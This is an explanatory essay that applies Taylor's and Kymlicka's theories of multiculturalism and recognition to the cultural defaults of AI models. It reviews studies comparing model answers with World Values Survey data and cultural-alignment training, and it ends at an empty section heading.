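# Multiculturalism, the politics of recognition and the cultural norms of global AI systems

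## What did Taylor and Kymlicka say cultural groups are owed?

A small number of companies build AI models that people in almost every country now use. People ask these models many questions on which cultures disagree, such as how much say parents should have in a marriage, what children owe to elderly relatives, and how to speak of God or of the dead. This raises the question of whose norms a model should follow. Political philosophers have long debated a similar question about states, namely what a society owes to cultural groups whose ways differ from the majority's. Multiculturalism is the common name for theories that favour accommodating such groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiculturalism* (2010), proponents of these theories reject the ideal of the "melting pot", in which minorities assimilate into the dominant culture, and want minorities to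 be able to keep their own identities and practices.

A model acquires its norms in several stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it picks up assumptions that are common in that text. Communities that publish a lot online therefore influence the model more than those that publish little. Developers then have people compare the model's answers, and adjust it to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. Many developers also write a specification, a document describing how the model should behave (when it should refuse a request, for example, or how it should handle a contested moral question), and train the model to conform to it. Finally, a business that builds a product on the model can give it standing instructions, such as to answer according to the law of a particular country, and users can add their own. A model's default is how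 it answers when nobody has told it which culture's norms to follow.

Two works by Canadian philosophers, neither about AI, have done much to shape the debate about what states owe cultural groups. Charles Taylor's essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) argues that a society can injure people through the picture of them it reflects back. Will Kymlicka's book *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) argues that the liberal principles of freedom and equality themselves call for special rights for some minorities.

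### Identity and recognition

Taylor uses "identity" to mean a person's understanding of who they are. Recognition means that others acknowledge a person's or group's identity and equal standing, and misrecognition means that others treat or portray them in a way that denies it, for instance through a demeaning image. Taylor's argument begins with how people come to have an identity. They learn the language in which they define themselves from people who matter to them, rather than inventing it alone. Taylor counts art, gesture and love as languages in this sense, along with words. Adults continue to define themselves in conversation with those people, or in a struggle against what those people want to see in them, and the conversation continues inwardly even after someone such as a parent has disappeared from their lives.

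If identity depends on other people in this way, other people can damage it. Members of a group that society has portrayed as inferior for generations may come to believe it. Taylor's examples are women in patriarchal societies, Black people in white societies, and the peoples whom Europeans colonised after 1492. He reports that, according to some feminists, women who have come to see themselves as inferior may be unable to take up new opportunities even when some of the objective obstacles are gone. He therefore calls due recognition "a vital human need" and not just a courtesy. He largely attributes the claim of harm to feminists, anti-racists and critics of colonialism, and he accepts that one may debate whether they exaggerate it. His own contribution is mostly to explain why the claim makes sense to modern people.

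Taylor's explanation is historical. In hierarchical societies a person's rank largely fixed their identity, and since everyone took the ranks for granted, recognition came with them. Two changes ended this. The idea that everyone has dignity replaced honour, which only some people can have. Then, in the late eighteenth century, an ideal of authenticity took hold, which Taylor associates with the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. It holds that each person has an original way of being human and misses the point of life by imitating someone else's. When people must discover their identity for themselves, recognition is no longer automatic. They have to win it from others, and they can fail. Herder applied the same idea to whole peoples, arguing, for instance, that Germans should not try to be second-rate Frenchmen. Taylor sees in this the seed of modern nationalism, both benign and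 malignant.

### Equal dignity and difference

Each of these changes produced its own politics of equal respect. Supporters of the politics of equal dignity seek the same rights for every citizen, and Taylor names the American civil rights movement of the 1960s as their greatest recent victory. This politics rests on a capacity that all people share, which for Immanuel Kant was the capacity to direct one's life by principles. Supporters of the politics of difference want others to acknowledge what sets an individual or a group apart. They object that the majority has ignored this distinctness or absorbed it into its own identity.

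Taylor thinks the politics of difference grew out of the politics of equal dignity. Everyone has an identity, so respecting everyone's identity equally means acknowledging what is distinctive about each. In practice the two conflict, because defenders of equal dignity want laws that ignore the differences between citizens. They can accept some temporary exceptions, such as preferential hiring or university admission for people from groups that suffered discrimination, on the ground that these will end once opportunities are equal. The same argument can't justify measures meant to keep a group distinct permanently, such as powers of self-government for Aboriginal bands in Canada, and they see such measures as discrimination. Defenders of difference reply that uniform rules force people into a mould that is untrue to them, and often add that the supposedly neutral mould is really the majority's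 own. Some go further and ask society to judge all cultures equally valuable, a demand Taylor resists in that form.

### Quebec and the goal of survival

Taylor examines the language laws of Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, to find out whether liberals can make room for difference. One law barred francophones and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, but allowed Canadian anglophones to do so. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and a third banned commercial signs in any other language. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban on signs, partly under the Charter of Rights adopted in 1982, but agreed that Quebec could reasonably require French on all signs if other languages could appear beside it. Quebec re-enacted the ban anyway, using a clause that lets legislatures override such judgments for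 a limited period. A proposed constitutional amendment, the Meech Lake accord, would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society" and made that status a basis for interpreting the Charter.

Many Canadians outside Quebec objected that a collective goal of this kind could override individual rights, and that it favoured one national group over the province's other residents. Taylor admits that some of the opposition was prejudice, but he also finds a serious philosophy in it, which he explains in the terms of the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On this view, a liberal state commits itself to treating all its citizens fairly and takes no position on what makes a life good. If it endorsed the majority's idea of a good life, it would be telling everyone else that theirs was worth less.

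A state of this kind could still protect French as it protects clean air, as a resource for anyone who wants it. Taylor replies that Quebec wanted more. Its governments meant to ensure that people in the future would wish to speak French. Their policies "actively seek to create members of the community", so no one can describe them as a service to people who already exist.

Taylor argues that a society may pursue such a goal and remain liberal, provided that it respects the diversity of those who do not share the goal and protects everyone's fundamental rights. Much then depends on which rights are fundamental. Taylor lists life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion, and he rules out any cultural variation in habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention. He distinguishes these from privileges and immunities that are important but that a government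 may restrict for a strong reason of public policy. He thinks the language of shop signs belongs in this second group. One can doubt this, because a shop sign is a form of speech, free speech is on his own list, and judges who sympathised with Quebec's aim still found a total ban excessive. Taylor relies on the liberal tradition to identify fundamental rights, counting those that liberals have regarded as crucial from the beginning, but that tradition does not settle a case like this one.

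### Kymlicka's argument from choice and equality

Taylor treats the survival of a culture as a good that a community may pursue in common, while Kymlicka starts from the interests of individuals. Kymlicka's first book, *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), was in part an answer to Taylor's earlier writing, as Kymlicka (2016) recalled in *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*. In the mid-1980s Taylor had argued that people become able to choose their own way of life only in a certain kind of society and culture, so anyone who values this ability should want the state to protect that culture. Kymlicka agreed, but he rejected Taylor's further claim that liberals could not support such protection because they imagined individuals as self-sufficient atoms and wanted the state to be neutral about the good life. He set out to derive the protection of minority cultures from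 liberal premises.

Kymlicka's argument in his 1995 book begins with what he calls a societal culture: a culture, usually with its own territory and language, that offers its members ways of life across the full range of human activities. Chandran Kukathas stresses in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, his 1997 critical survey of the book, that such a culture exists in schools, media, the economy and government as well as in shared memories and values. For Kymlicka, freedom consists in making choices. A societal culture supplies the options and makes them meaningful, so people who lose their culture lose some of their freedom. He mainly means the freedom to move around within a culture, refuse some of its roles and decide which of its features deserve to last, rather than the freedom to leave one's language and history behind.

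Kymlicka argues that people need their own culture, even when another might offer just as many options, because most people have a deep bond with the culture they grew up in and their self-respect depends partly on the respect that others show to their group. He draws on Taylor here. In *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism* (2016), Eamonn Callan objects that many people pursue a satisfactory life among fellow citizens with whom they feel little common nationality, and that they do not always experience this as a loss. Kymlicka conceded in his reply that his claim needs qualification, for instance for very small cultures and for cultures that merge over a long time.

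Kymlicka next argues from equality. A majority can usually count on its culture surviving without special effort, but others may outbid a minority for resources and outvote it on policy, and its institutions may decay as a result. Its members did not choose to be born into this position. Kymlicka relies on a principle that critics call luck egalitarianism, which holds that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, while society should share the burden of circumstances that nobody chose. Most egalitarians already apply this principle to children born into poor families, and Kymlicka extends it to children born into minority cultures. He concludes that the majority must bear part of the burden of making those cultures secure.

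Kymlicka argues that neither laws against discrimination nor individual rights are enough. A state must run its schools and offices in some language, which favours the people who speak it. Individual rights can also leave a minority unprotected. For example, Kymlicka (1998) explains in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that if enough people from the majority move to a minority's homeland, they can outvote the minority there without violating anyone's individual rights. He therefore thinks equality requires group-differentiated rights, which people hold because they belong to a particular cultural group. He supports such rights where they protect a group from outside decisions, but opposes them where they would let a group restrict its own members' freedom.

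### Three kinds of right and who may claim them

Kymlicka insists that no single formula fits every group, and he sorts groups by how they became minorities. National minorities, such as the Québécois, the Maori and Puerto Ricans, governed themselves on their own territory until a larger state incorporated them by conquest, colonisation or federation. He includes Indigenous peoples in this category. Ethnic groups are people who migrated as individuals or families, and their descendants. The table lists the rights he assigns to each.

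| Right | What it provides | Who may claim it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Political power over a unit that the group substantially controls, roughly matching its homeland | National minorities, including Indigenous peoples | Quebec's autonomy within Canada; the limited sovereignty of Native American tribes |
| Polyethnic | Exemptions and support that let people express their culture without harming their prospects in the wider society | Immigrant groups and religious minorities | Exemption of Sikhs from motorcycle helmet laws; relief for Jews and Muslims from a working week built around the Christian calendar |
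| Special representation | Guaranteed political representation, as a temporary remedy for systematic disadvantage | Either kind of group, in some circumstances | Ethnic quotas for seats in a legislature |

In Kymlicka's theory, the same principle about luck and choice entitles immigrants to less than national minorities. He holds that most immigrants chose to leave their societal culture, whereas conquered peoples did not. Immigrants may keep their traditions, and the host society must adapt its institutions to let them do so, but they may not claim the means to build a separate society with its own government. Kukathas doubts that choice can justify this difference. Refugees and the children of migrants did not choose to move, nor did the convicts whom Britain sent to Australia or the Africans whom slavers took to America. He suggests that involuntary migrants may even be the majority.

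By 2016 Kymlicka was arguing that letting immigrants settle and govern part of a state's territory would allow them to colonise it, as European settlers did in the Americas. Because this argument does not depend on whether immigrants chose to move, it explains why even refugees have no claim to territory, though it leaves open what else society owes them for a loss they did not choose. But he also wrote that it is fundamentally unjust to demand that immigrants integrate into a nation that makes no accommodation for them.

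Callan raises a different difficulty about self-government. Suppose one of Canada's First Nations would probably lose more of its distinct culture under self-government than without it. Its claim to self-government would hardly be weaker. If so, the right must rest at least partly on something other than culture, such as the theft of land or the breach of treaties. Kymlicka accepted the point and added that these other grounds usually strengthen a minority's case.

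### Taylor's objection about future generations

In footnote 16 of his essay, Taylor wrote that he found Kymlicka's 1989 book interesting and tightly argued, but thought it missed what French Canadians and Indigenous peoples were asking for. He accepted that Kymlicka's reasoning may hold for living people who belong to a culture under pressure and can flourish only within it, but argued that it cannot justify measures to keep the culture going through indefinite future generations. French could fade from Quebec so slowly that every child grew up with secure access to some societal culture, with later children having access to an English-speaking one. No individual would ever lack a context in which to choose, yet what French Canadians call *la survivance* would have failed.

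Kymlicka's 1989 book offered only a thin account of what it means for a culture to last. He distinguished a culture's structure, the community that gives its members a context of choice, from its character, the norms and institutions it has at a given time. Quebec's schools, politics and religious life changed rapidly during the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, but on his account the culture itself continued. Callan answers that a community's continuity cannot be all that matters. China remained the same community through the Cultural Revolution, but its institutions broke down, and people lost the setting in which they could plan their lives.

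In his 1995 book, Kymlicka defines a culture as "an intergenerational community" (quoted in Arjun Tremblay's *The Canadian School of Thought*) with its own institutions, territory, language and history. Living members therefore need access to something that by its nature outlasts them. The self-government rights in the book also do not expire with the people who first win them. A national minority that controls its own schools and public offices can pass on its language to its children much as a majority does, and Kymlicka later wrote that such institutions serve to "uphold and reproduce" the group's cultural structure. This reasoning would justify much of what Quebec has done.

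Kymlicka's argument would not justify everything that Taylor has in mind. Kymlicka wants every national group to have the opportunity to maintain itself as a distinct culture, and he requires that its members stay free to question and revise what they inherit. Quebec's school law is an awkward case for him because it binds francophone parents as well as immigrants. He could defend it as a protection against the influence of the English-speaking majority around Quebec. But if young Quebecers had a secure French-speaking society and still drifted towards English, Taylor's argument would give the government a reason to stop them, within the limits of the fundamental liberties, and Kymlicka's would not.

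## Can one AI model be neutral between cultures?

If one model could treat every culture alike, cultural groups would have little to ask of the companies that build it. Kymlicka and Taylor both deny that a state can be neutral in this way, but for different reasons. Kymlicka argues on practical grounds that a government has to choose which language its schools and offices use and which days they close.

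Taylor accepts part of the charge that supposedly neutral rules are really the majority's own, "a particularism masquerading as the universal". Some liberals believe that their principles offer neutral ground for all cultures if everyone keeps religion out of politics. Taylor answers that mainstream Islam does not separate religion from politics in this way, and that the separation itself grew out of Christianity. His example is the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, in which Iran's leader called for Rushdie's death. A liberal state has to forbid incitement to murder whatever anyone's tradition holds. Taylor therefore calls liberalism "a fighting creed" and thinks it can draw such lines without contradicting itself.

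A state can reduce the disadvantage that Kymlicka describes, for example by adding a second official language, but not the one that Taylor describes, because it intends to keep the limits it has set.

Kymlicka's version is somewhat weaker when applied to an AI model. Everyone in an office has to share a working language, whereas a model can answer one user in Danish and the next in Yoruba. It could still favour some cultures, either by answering less well in some languages or by giving the same culture's views in all of them.

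### Epistemic subordination

*Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026), a legal essay, extends Kymlicka's argument to generative AI. Kymlicka wrote that the state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities, and thereby disadvantages others". In Abiri and Towfigh's account, minority rights counteract this by reserving space for a minority to follow its own norms, through bilingual education, religious exemptions and its own institutions. Earlier technologies left that space intact because a minority school could choose its library books, but it cannot choose the assumptions inside a model. A religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum also brings in a framework that defaults to secular Western reasoning, and a minority-language classroom brings in a tool that treats its language as marginal. Most minorities also cannot build their own foundation model (the large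 general model underlying many products). Abiri and Towfigh put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and most minority languages do not have enough text.

Abiri and Towfigh use the term "epistemic subordination" for a situation in which the majority's way of knowing becomes the default and every other way becomes a deviation from it. They trace it to three stages in the making of a model. First, developers train models mostly on internet text, in which English and Western assumptions dominate. Training then compresses this text into billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can trace an answer back to its sources. Finally, developers align the model with human values, but Abiri and Towfigh argue that this changes its outputs but not its underlying knowledge. They conclude that the law should regulate how companies build models as well as how people use them.

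The claim about alignment is too strong. It fits instructions and filters, which do not change a model's parameters. Abiri and Towfigh mention Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after its developers instructed it to generate diverse images. But further training on human ratings or written principles does change the parameters, and two of the remedies that Abiri and Towfigh cite depend on such training. One is a set of culturally grounded examples in Indian languages for use after the initial training, and the other redesigns alignment so that a model represents a range of human values instead of the majority's. If such remedies can work, alignment helps to determine the default and can also change it. A narrower and more plausible claim is that later training can probably alter a model's advice about marriage more easily than it can supply knowledge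 that a community has never published.

Cost is also less of an obstacle to another remedy on their list, in which a general model draws on small models, each trained on one community's knowledge and norms. A community could afford to contribute to such a system, though it would still depend on somebody else's general model.

### Does a model that speaks a language share its speakers' views?

Abiri and Towfigh write that the best models reach about 70 per cent accuracy in English but only 40 per cent in languages such as Swahili. The benchmark they cite, *MMLU-ProX* (2025) by Xuan, Yang and colleagues, shows a much smaller gap for Swahili, though a large one for Wolof and Yoruba. It contains the same 11,829 exam questions in each of 29 languages. The best scores among the models in its main comparison were 80.7 per cent in English, 75.0 in Swahili, 58.6 in Wolof and 57.0 in Yoruba. The gap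 between English and other languages tended to be smaller in larger models. From the smallest to the largest of four versions of the Chinese model Qwen3, the score rose by 12.6 points in English and 20.5 in Wolof. Since the figures date from 2025, they probably overstate the gap for the best current models.

Exam scores reveal little about norms. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models with a better command of a language more closely match the opinions of its speakers. They asked six models from Google and OpenAI, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and without naming a country, to imagine how randomly chosen people would respond on topics such as family, religion and the environment. They compared the proportion of favourable answers with the proportions in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which question representative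 samples of adults in 92 countries.

Google's models came closer to human opinion in all four languages as their language skills improved. OpenAI's clearly did so only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched human opinion less closely. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion. The same was true of three models in Danish and none in Portuguese. Even the closest matches were weak, with correlations of around 0.4. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can get better at Dutch without its answers moving closer to Dutch opinion.

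### Claude and the World Values Survey

A developer's written specification may also shape a model's default. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) investigated this for Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, calls its specification a constitution. Pourdavood selected 55 items from the World Values Survey, favouring those on which countries disagree most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came fourteenth, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya came last, at just under 0.3. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same answers.

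On 31 of the 47 items with enough data, Claude's answer fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, for instance, Claude answered 10 out of 10, while the averages ran from 1.1 to 9.0. Pourdavood says that no human population holds such positions. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares a single respondent with averages. A country that averages 9 must contain many people who answer 10. One item, about having drug addicts as neighbours, offers only two answers, so every individual who answers it falls outside the range of averages. Pourdavood concedes that answers at the ends of the scales may inflate the result. The ranking of countries is less affected by this problem.

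Taylor writes that it would be bad enough for a state to force people into a uniform mould that belonged to nobody in particular, and mentions Solzhenitsyn's view that Soviet communism was alien even to Russians. If the mould belongs to one culture, there is a further injustice, because only people from other cultures have to change. Claude's answers don't match any country's averages, but a typical German would have to change much less than a typical Pakistani to agree with Claude.

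People seldom ask a model to fill in a survey, so Pourdavood also rewrote the survey items as requests for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do now that their 19-year-old son has said he is gay. Claude received each request once without a location and once for each of 12 countries, with an opening sentence that gave the user's country. A separate copy of Claude scored the replies on the survey's scales, and a human coder who checked 40 of them largely agreed with its scores.

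Naming a country made almost no difference to Claude's advice. The average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. For the 11 countries with survey data, three quarters of the comparisons showed no change, and 60 per cent of the changes were towards opinion in the named country. Pourdavood's abstract reports that Claude adapted its rhetorical framing, but the detailed results show much the same mix of styles for every country. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's values or culture in only 3.5 per cent of replies.

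It isn't clear that Claude should have changed its answers more. A parent in Cairo who asks about a gay son has not said that they agree with most Egyptians about homosexuality, and may be asking because they don't. Pourdavood also accepts that a fuller description of the user's circumstances might have had more effect.

Claude's refusals give more support to Taylor's version of the argument. Claude readily disagreed that men make better leaders than women, but declined to say whether it believed in God. Pourdavood suggests that Claude was trained to treat equality as a matter of principle and faith as a matter of personal identity. This resembles the division between public principle and private religion that Taylor attributes to Western liberalism. Declining to answer seems neutral mainly to people who already accept that division.

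Pourdavood could not determine how much of this pattern comes from the constitution, since internet text and human ratings could also produce it. Both models predate the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, and Pourdavood connects their answers to earlier principles, such as choosing the "least discriminatory" response, which push a model towards the end of a scale. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values".

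This wording leaves room for more than one moral tradition, but it does not make the document neutral. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be honest, to care about users' long-term flourishing and to respect their right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Cultures disagree about whether marriage falls within a person's own purview, so a model takes a side whether it tells a daughter that the choice is hers or that she should defer to her parents.

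### How reliable are these tests?

Several researchers doubt that survey questions can measure a model's values at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions and varied only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answers. The resulting shifts in the models' responses were often larger than the standard deviation between countries. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the value of saving lives in different countries. It favoured some nationalities when it had to choose, a pattern that Mazeika and colleagues had earlier interpreted as a deep bias. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

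Telling a model which country to represent did not solve the problem. Even with prompts that Khan and colleagues had optimised for this, the models' answers were almost twice as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models portrayed all countries in much the same way, placing them close to the middle of nearly every scale. A country whose real average is near the middle could therefore appear well represented by accident. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025), Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez found that GPT-4o's similarity to Chinese opinion rose from 0.60 to 0.68 when it reasoned before answering, although the margins of error overlap.

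Surveys are also an imperfect guide to people's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations. When models simulated members of these communities, they understated the diversity within each one and reflected some subgroups more than others. So a model could match a national survey and still give advice that many people in the country would find strange.

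These criticisms weaken some findings more than others. Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency predicted its cultural fit better than its language ability did, so noise may explain part of their result. Pourdavood got identical answers on all five runs for 40 of 47 items. Without the survey instructions, Claude refused far more often, but the answers it did give hardly changed. However, Pourdavood did not test whether the order of the options affected the answers. It is reasonable to conclude that Claude leaned towards liberal answers on divisive questions, but not to rely on the exact distance between its answers and those of any country.

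Khan and colleagues do not regard such tests as worthless. The instability they found also does not make a model neutral. If a model's advice about a marriage depends on how someone phrases the question, each person still receives particular advice and cannot know what another phrasing would have produced.

### Is an AI company like a state?

Even if no model is neutral, AI companies do not necessarily owe anyone a remedy. Newspapers are not neutral between cultures, and few people think each one must serve them all. Kymlicka's argument concerns the state, which people cannot easily escape. It taxes its residents, requires their children to attend school and enforces its laws. An AI company has no such powers, and its users can switch to another model or use none. Kymlicka's argument from equality also requires the majority to bear part of the burden of keeping minority cultures secure. People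 who use the same model in different countries share no treasury or legislature, so it is unclear which majority would owe what to whom.

Taylor's argument depends on citizenship too. He thinks it is awkward to tell people who object to liberal principles, "This is how we do things here", because many of them are citizens of the same society. Most of an American company's users abroad are not fellow citizens, which might suggest that the company owes them less of an explanation. But "This is how we do things here" is also less convincing coming from a company, since its users in Cairo or Lahore are not "here" and have no vote on its rules.

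One reply is that a technology can restrict people's choices without coercing them, because they depend on it. Abiri and Towfigh describe a society in which AI is a primary source of information and culture, so people form their opinions within the limits of what models offer. A student there who refused to use a model might fall behind the others, and the freedom to refuse would be worth little. The strength of this reply depends on how much people rely on models, which Abiri and Towfigh assume rather than measure.

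The option to switch models is limited because few organisations can afford to train a foundation model, and switching helps only if the alternatives have different defaults. Earlier studies that Pourdavood reviews placed OpenAI's models, like Claude, close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3, had the highest average scores in the main comparison by Xuan and colleagues, and anyone can download and adapt them. Users who dislike American defaults therefore have alternatives, though a small minority may find that none reflects its norms.

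The analogy is closest when a government puts a model into schools or public offices. A pupil cannot switch to another model, taxpayers share the cost, and the people affected are fellow citizens. Kymlicka's argument then applies directly to the government, not to the company that supplied the model. The government would have to justify the model's defaults to its minorities, just as it has to justify the language of its schools. Abiri and Towfigh want the law to govern training, which would place duties on the developer whoever the customer was. Those duties are harder to defend on Kymlicka's grounds when an adult chooses to consult a chatbot at home, unless dependence or a lack of real alternatives means the choice is not free.

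## Does matching a culture's values amount to recognising it?

If a model's defaults lean towards some cultures, an obvious remedy is to adapt it to the others. Researchers call this cultural alignment, which means training or instructing a model so that its answers fit a given culture's values and norms. They mostly judge success by how closely the model's answers match those of people from that culture. But a model could match a group's opinions without improving the group's standing, and its answers could fit the group as a whole without reflecting the views of many members.

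### Training a model to match

Researchers usually collect a group's survey answers or its ratings of a model's replies, train the model to reproduce them, and score how closely it does so. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Czolgowski and Iyasele applied this method to three models, one each from the United States, Poland and China. They asked each model to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 kinds of people from those countries would, each defined by country, sex, age and education. They then measured how far they would have to shift each model's answers along the scale to reproduce the real spread of opinion. A shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts for less than one from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

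Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained the models further on the five kinds of people they had matched worst. This took under 15 minutes on a single chip and reduced the Polish model's error by 16.8 per cent, but much of the remaining error shifted to other groups. The group the Polish model matched worst changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people.

A better score can also come with a loss of variety. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on survey answers from 14 countries. The training raised every model's agreement with the people it was imitating, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models also began to give nearly the same answers whichever country they were imitating. Real people's answers differed between countries by 37.9 points on the scale used. The models' answers differed between countries by 17.5 to 31.2 points before the training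 and by at most 10.6 afterwards. Asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much", though most respondents trusted such people somewhat. The study tested only small models and one training technique, with as few as 20 respondents per country, so larger models and other techniques may do better.

### The presumption of equal worth

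Taylor's essay ends with a dispute about what schools and universities teach. Critics wanted fewer "dead white males" on reading lists, mainly because the existing lists gave students from the groups left out a demeaning picture of themselves. Taylor finds a stronger demand behind this, that all cultures be judged equally valuable. He instead defends the presumption that any culture that has animated a whole society for a considerable time has something important to offer all human beings.

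The presumption is only a starting hypothesis, and it does not cover every part of a culture or every period of its history. People have to test it by studying the culture, and at first they may have little idea what would make that culture valuable. Someone who judges an Indian raga by the standards of European keyboard music will miss the point. Taylor argues that the listener instead needs a "fusion of horizons", a phrase he borrows from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. The listener develops new terms for comparing the two traditions and comes to see the familiar standards as one possibility among others. If they come to admire the raga, they do so by standards they did not have at the start.

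Taylor defends the presumption by arguing that a culture which has given meaning to many people of different temperaments over a long period almost certainly contains something admirable, even if it also contains much to reject. He thinks it would be arrogant to rule this out in advance, but he is unsure whether anyone can demand the presumption as a right.

Taylor is certain that nobody can demand a favourable judgement of a culture's worth. Such a judgement should depend on what someone finds in the culture, so no moral principle can settle it beforehand. Anyone who gives a favourable judgement on demand is only pretending to respect the culture, which Taylor calls an act of "breathtaking condescension". Doing so also makes cultures look more alike than they are, because people who have not studied a culture can only judge it by their own standards, and so they praise it for resembling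 theirs. Taylor discusses a remark attributed to the novelist Saul Bellow, that he would read the Zulus' Tolstoy when they produced one. Anyone who says this assumes that excellence must take a European form, but so does a well-meaning critic who searches every culture for "artists" and "works" to add to a reading list.

Taylor's objection, though not about AI, also applies to a developer who instructs a model to speak well of every culture. The developer has decided on praise before anyone asks a question, so a user who knows about the instruction learns nothing from it. The model would probably also rely on terms of approval common in its training text. It might praise one people's land customs as sustainable and another's councils as democratic, when both peoples would explain these practices by what they owe their ancestors.

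An instruction based on the presumption could instead tell the model to assume that a long-lived practice has a point, to explain that point in the terms its followers use, and to report what critics say, including those within the culture. Training on survey answers does not achieve this, because a model can learn which option most Moroccans choose without learning to explain why. A conversation normally doesn't change a model's standards either, since its parameters stay fixed while people use it. But the user's standards can change, and a model that explains an unfamiliar practice well could help with the kind of study Taylor has in mind.

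### Can a machine recognise anyone?

Taylor takes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel the idea that recognition satisfies people only when it comes from an equal. In Hegel's story of the master and the slave, the acknowledgement the master wins is worth little to him because it comes from someone who is no longer free. A model trained to give answers people like is in a position somewhat similar to the slave's. Its expressions of respect mean little because it was never free to withhold them.

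Misrecognition, unlike recognition, does not seem to have to come from an equal. Taylor takes seriously the claim that a reading list can give students a demeaning picture of themselves, even though a list cannot recognise anyone. A model can do the same to far more people, and can also spread a demeaning picture of a group to people who have never met a member of it. If this extension of Taylor's argument is right, a group can ask that a model not demean it, but recognition has to come from people. Those people include the developers, who can study a culture seriously before adapting a model to it or settle for a better score on matching the culture's values.

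### From accuracy to equal standing

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, apply theories of recognition directly to AI. They object to accuracy as the goal because an accurate portrayal can help keep a group's status low. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce but arguably reinforced the association of women with lower-status jobs. Engelmann and Susser do not conclude that models should always show an idealised world, since people also need to be able to trust a model's output.

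Someone also has to decide what counts as accurate. Developers can invite members of a group to help, but may still choose the participants, set the questions and decide whether the answers change anything. Even a fair procedure would face the problem that cultures have no agreed boundaries and their members argue about what belongs to them. Engelmann and Susser draw on the political theorist Seyla Benhabib, who treats a culture as a conversation among many voices across generations. A training target fixes that conversation at one moment. Recruiting more varied raters does not prevent this if developers combine their judgements into a single number. Members may also feel pressure to conform to a description of their culture set by its most powerful members.

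Engelmann and Susser propose replacing accuracy with parity of participation, a standard from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. It requires that all adult members of society can interact as peers. People need enough material resources to do this, and institutions must not follow norms that treat some kinds of people as inferior. A group that claims recognition must show that prevailing norms lower its members' standing relative to others, and that the practice it wants recognised would not subordinate some of its own members. White supremacists who say that living beside other races injures their self-esteem have no valid claim, because satisfying it would subordinate other people.

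Fraser (2000) argues in *Rethinking Recognition* that Taylor's focus on damage to people's identity encourages groups to impose a single identity on their members and hides the struggle within each group over who may represent it. She instead defines misrecognition as "an institutionalized relation of social subordination". Under this definition, feeling injured or insulted is neither necessary nor sufficient for being misrecognised. To find out whether an AI model misrecognises a group, a follower of Taylor would therefore ask what the group's members have come to believe about themselves, while a follower of Fraser would examine how schools, employers and officials treat them.

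In *Identity or Status?*, Zurn (2003) defends Taylor against part of this criticism. Taylor expects people who study another culture to have their own standards transformed, so he can hardly think of cultures as fixed and closed. But Zurn shares Fraser's worry that Taylor pays too little attention to how groups pressure their members.

Fraser's emphasis on institutions also makes her theory difficult to apply to chatbots. She holds that demeaning images amount to misrecognition only if institutions act on them. Zurn gives the example of Italian Americans, who may still face stereotypes but perhaps no longer face institutions that keep them from taking part as equals. An insulting answer from a chatbot could fall short of misrecognition for the same reason. That reasoning would not apply if a school or an employer relied on the model, or if so many people used it that its answers shaped how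 they treated one another. Engelmann and Susser accept that an inaccurate answer is unjust only if it contributes to a hierarchy of status, but they offer no way to measure whether it does.

Researchers who measure accuracy can reply that their method at least detects problems. Zhang and colleagues found that their training made every family of models worse at imitating one kind of Nigerian respondent, in one case lowering the match from 51.5 to 37.6. Public debate is unlikely to have uncovered that. Engelmann and Susser agree that inaccuracy can be a sign of misrecognition. Fraser's standard of parity gives developers no comparable procedure, because she holds that people must debate each case in public. Zurn doubts that they could settle these debates without judging which ways of life are good, a judgement Fraser hoped to avoid as far as possible.

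This reply justifies measuring accuracy, but not treating it as the goal. A developer can learn from a match score which groups a model portrays badly, but not which errors matter most or whether an accurate answer does harm.

### A country divided 70 to 30

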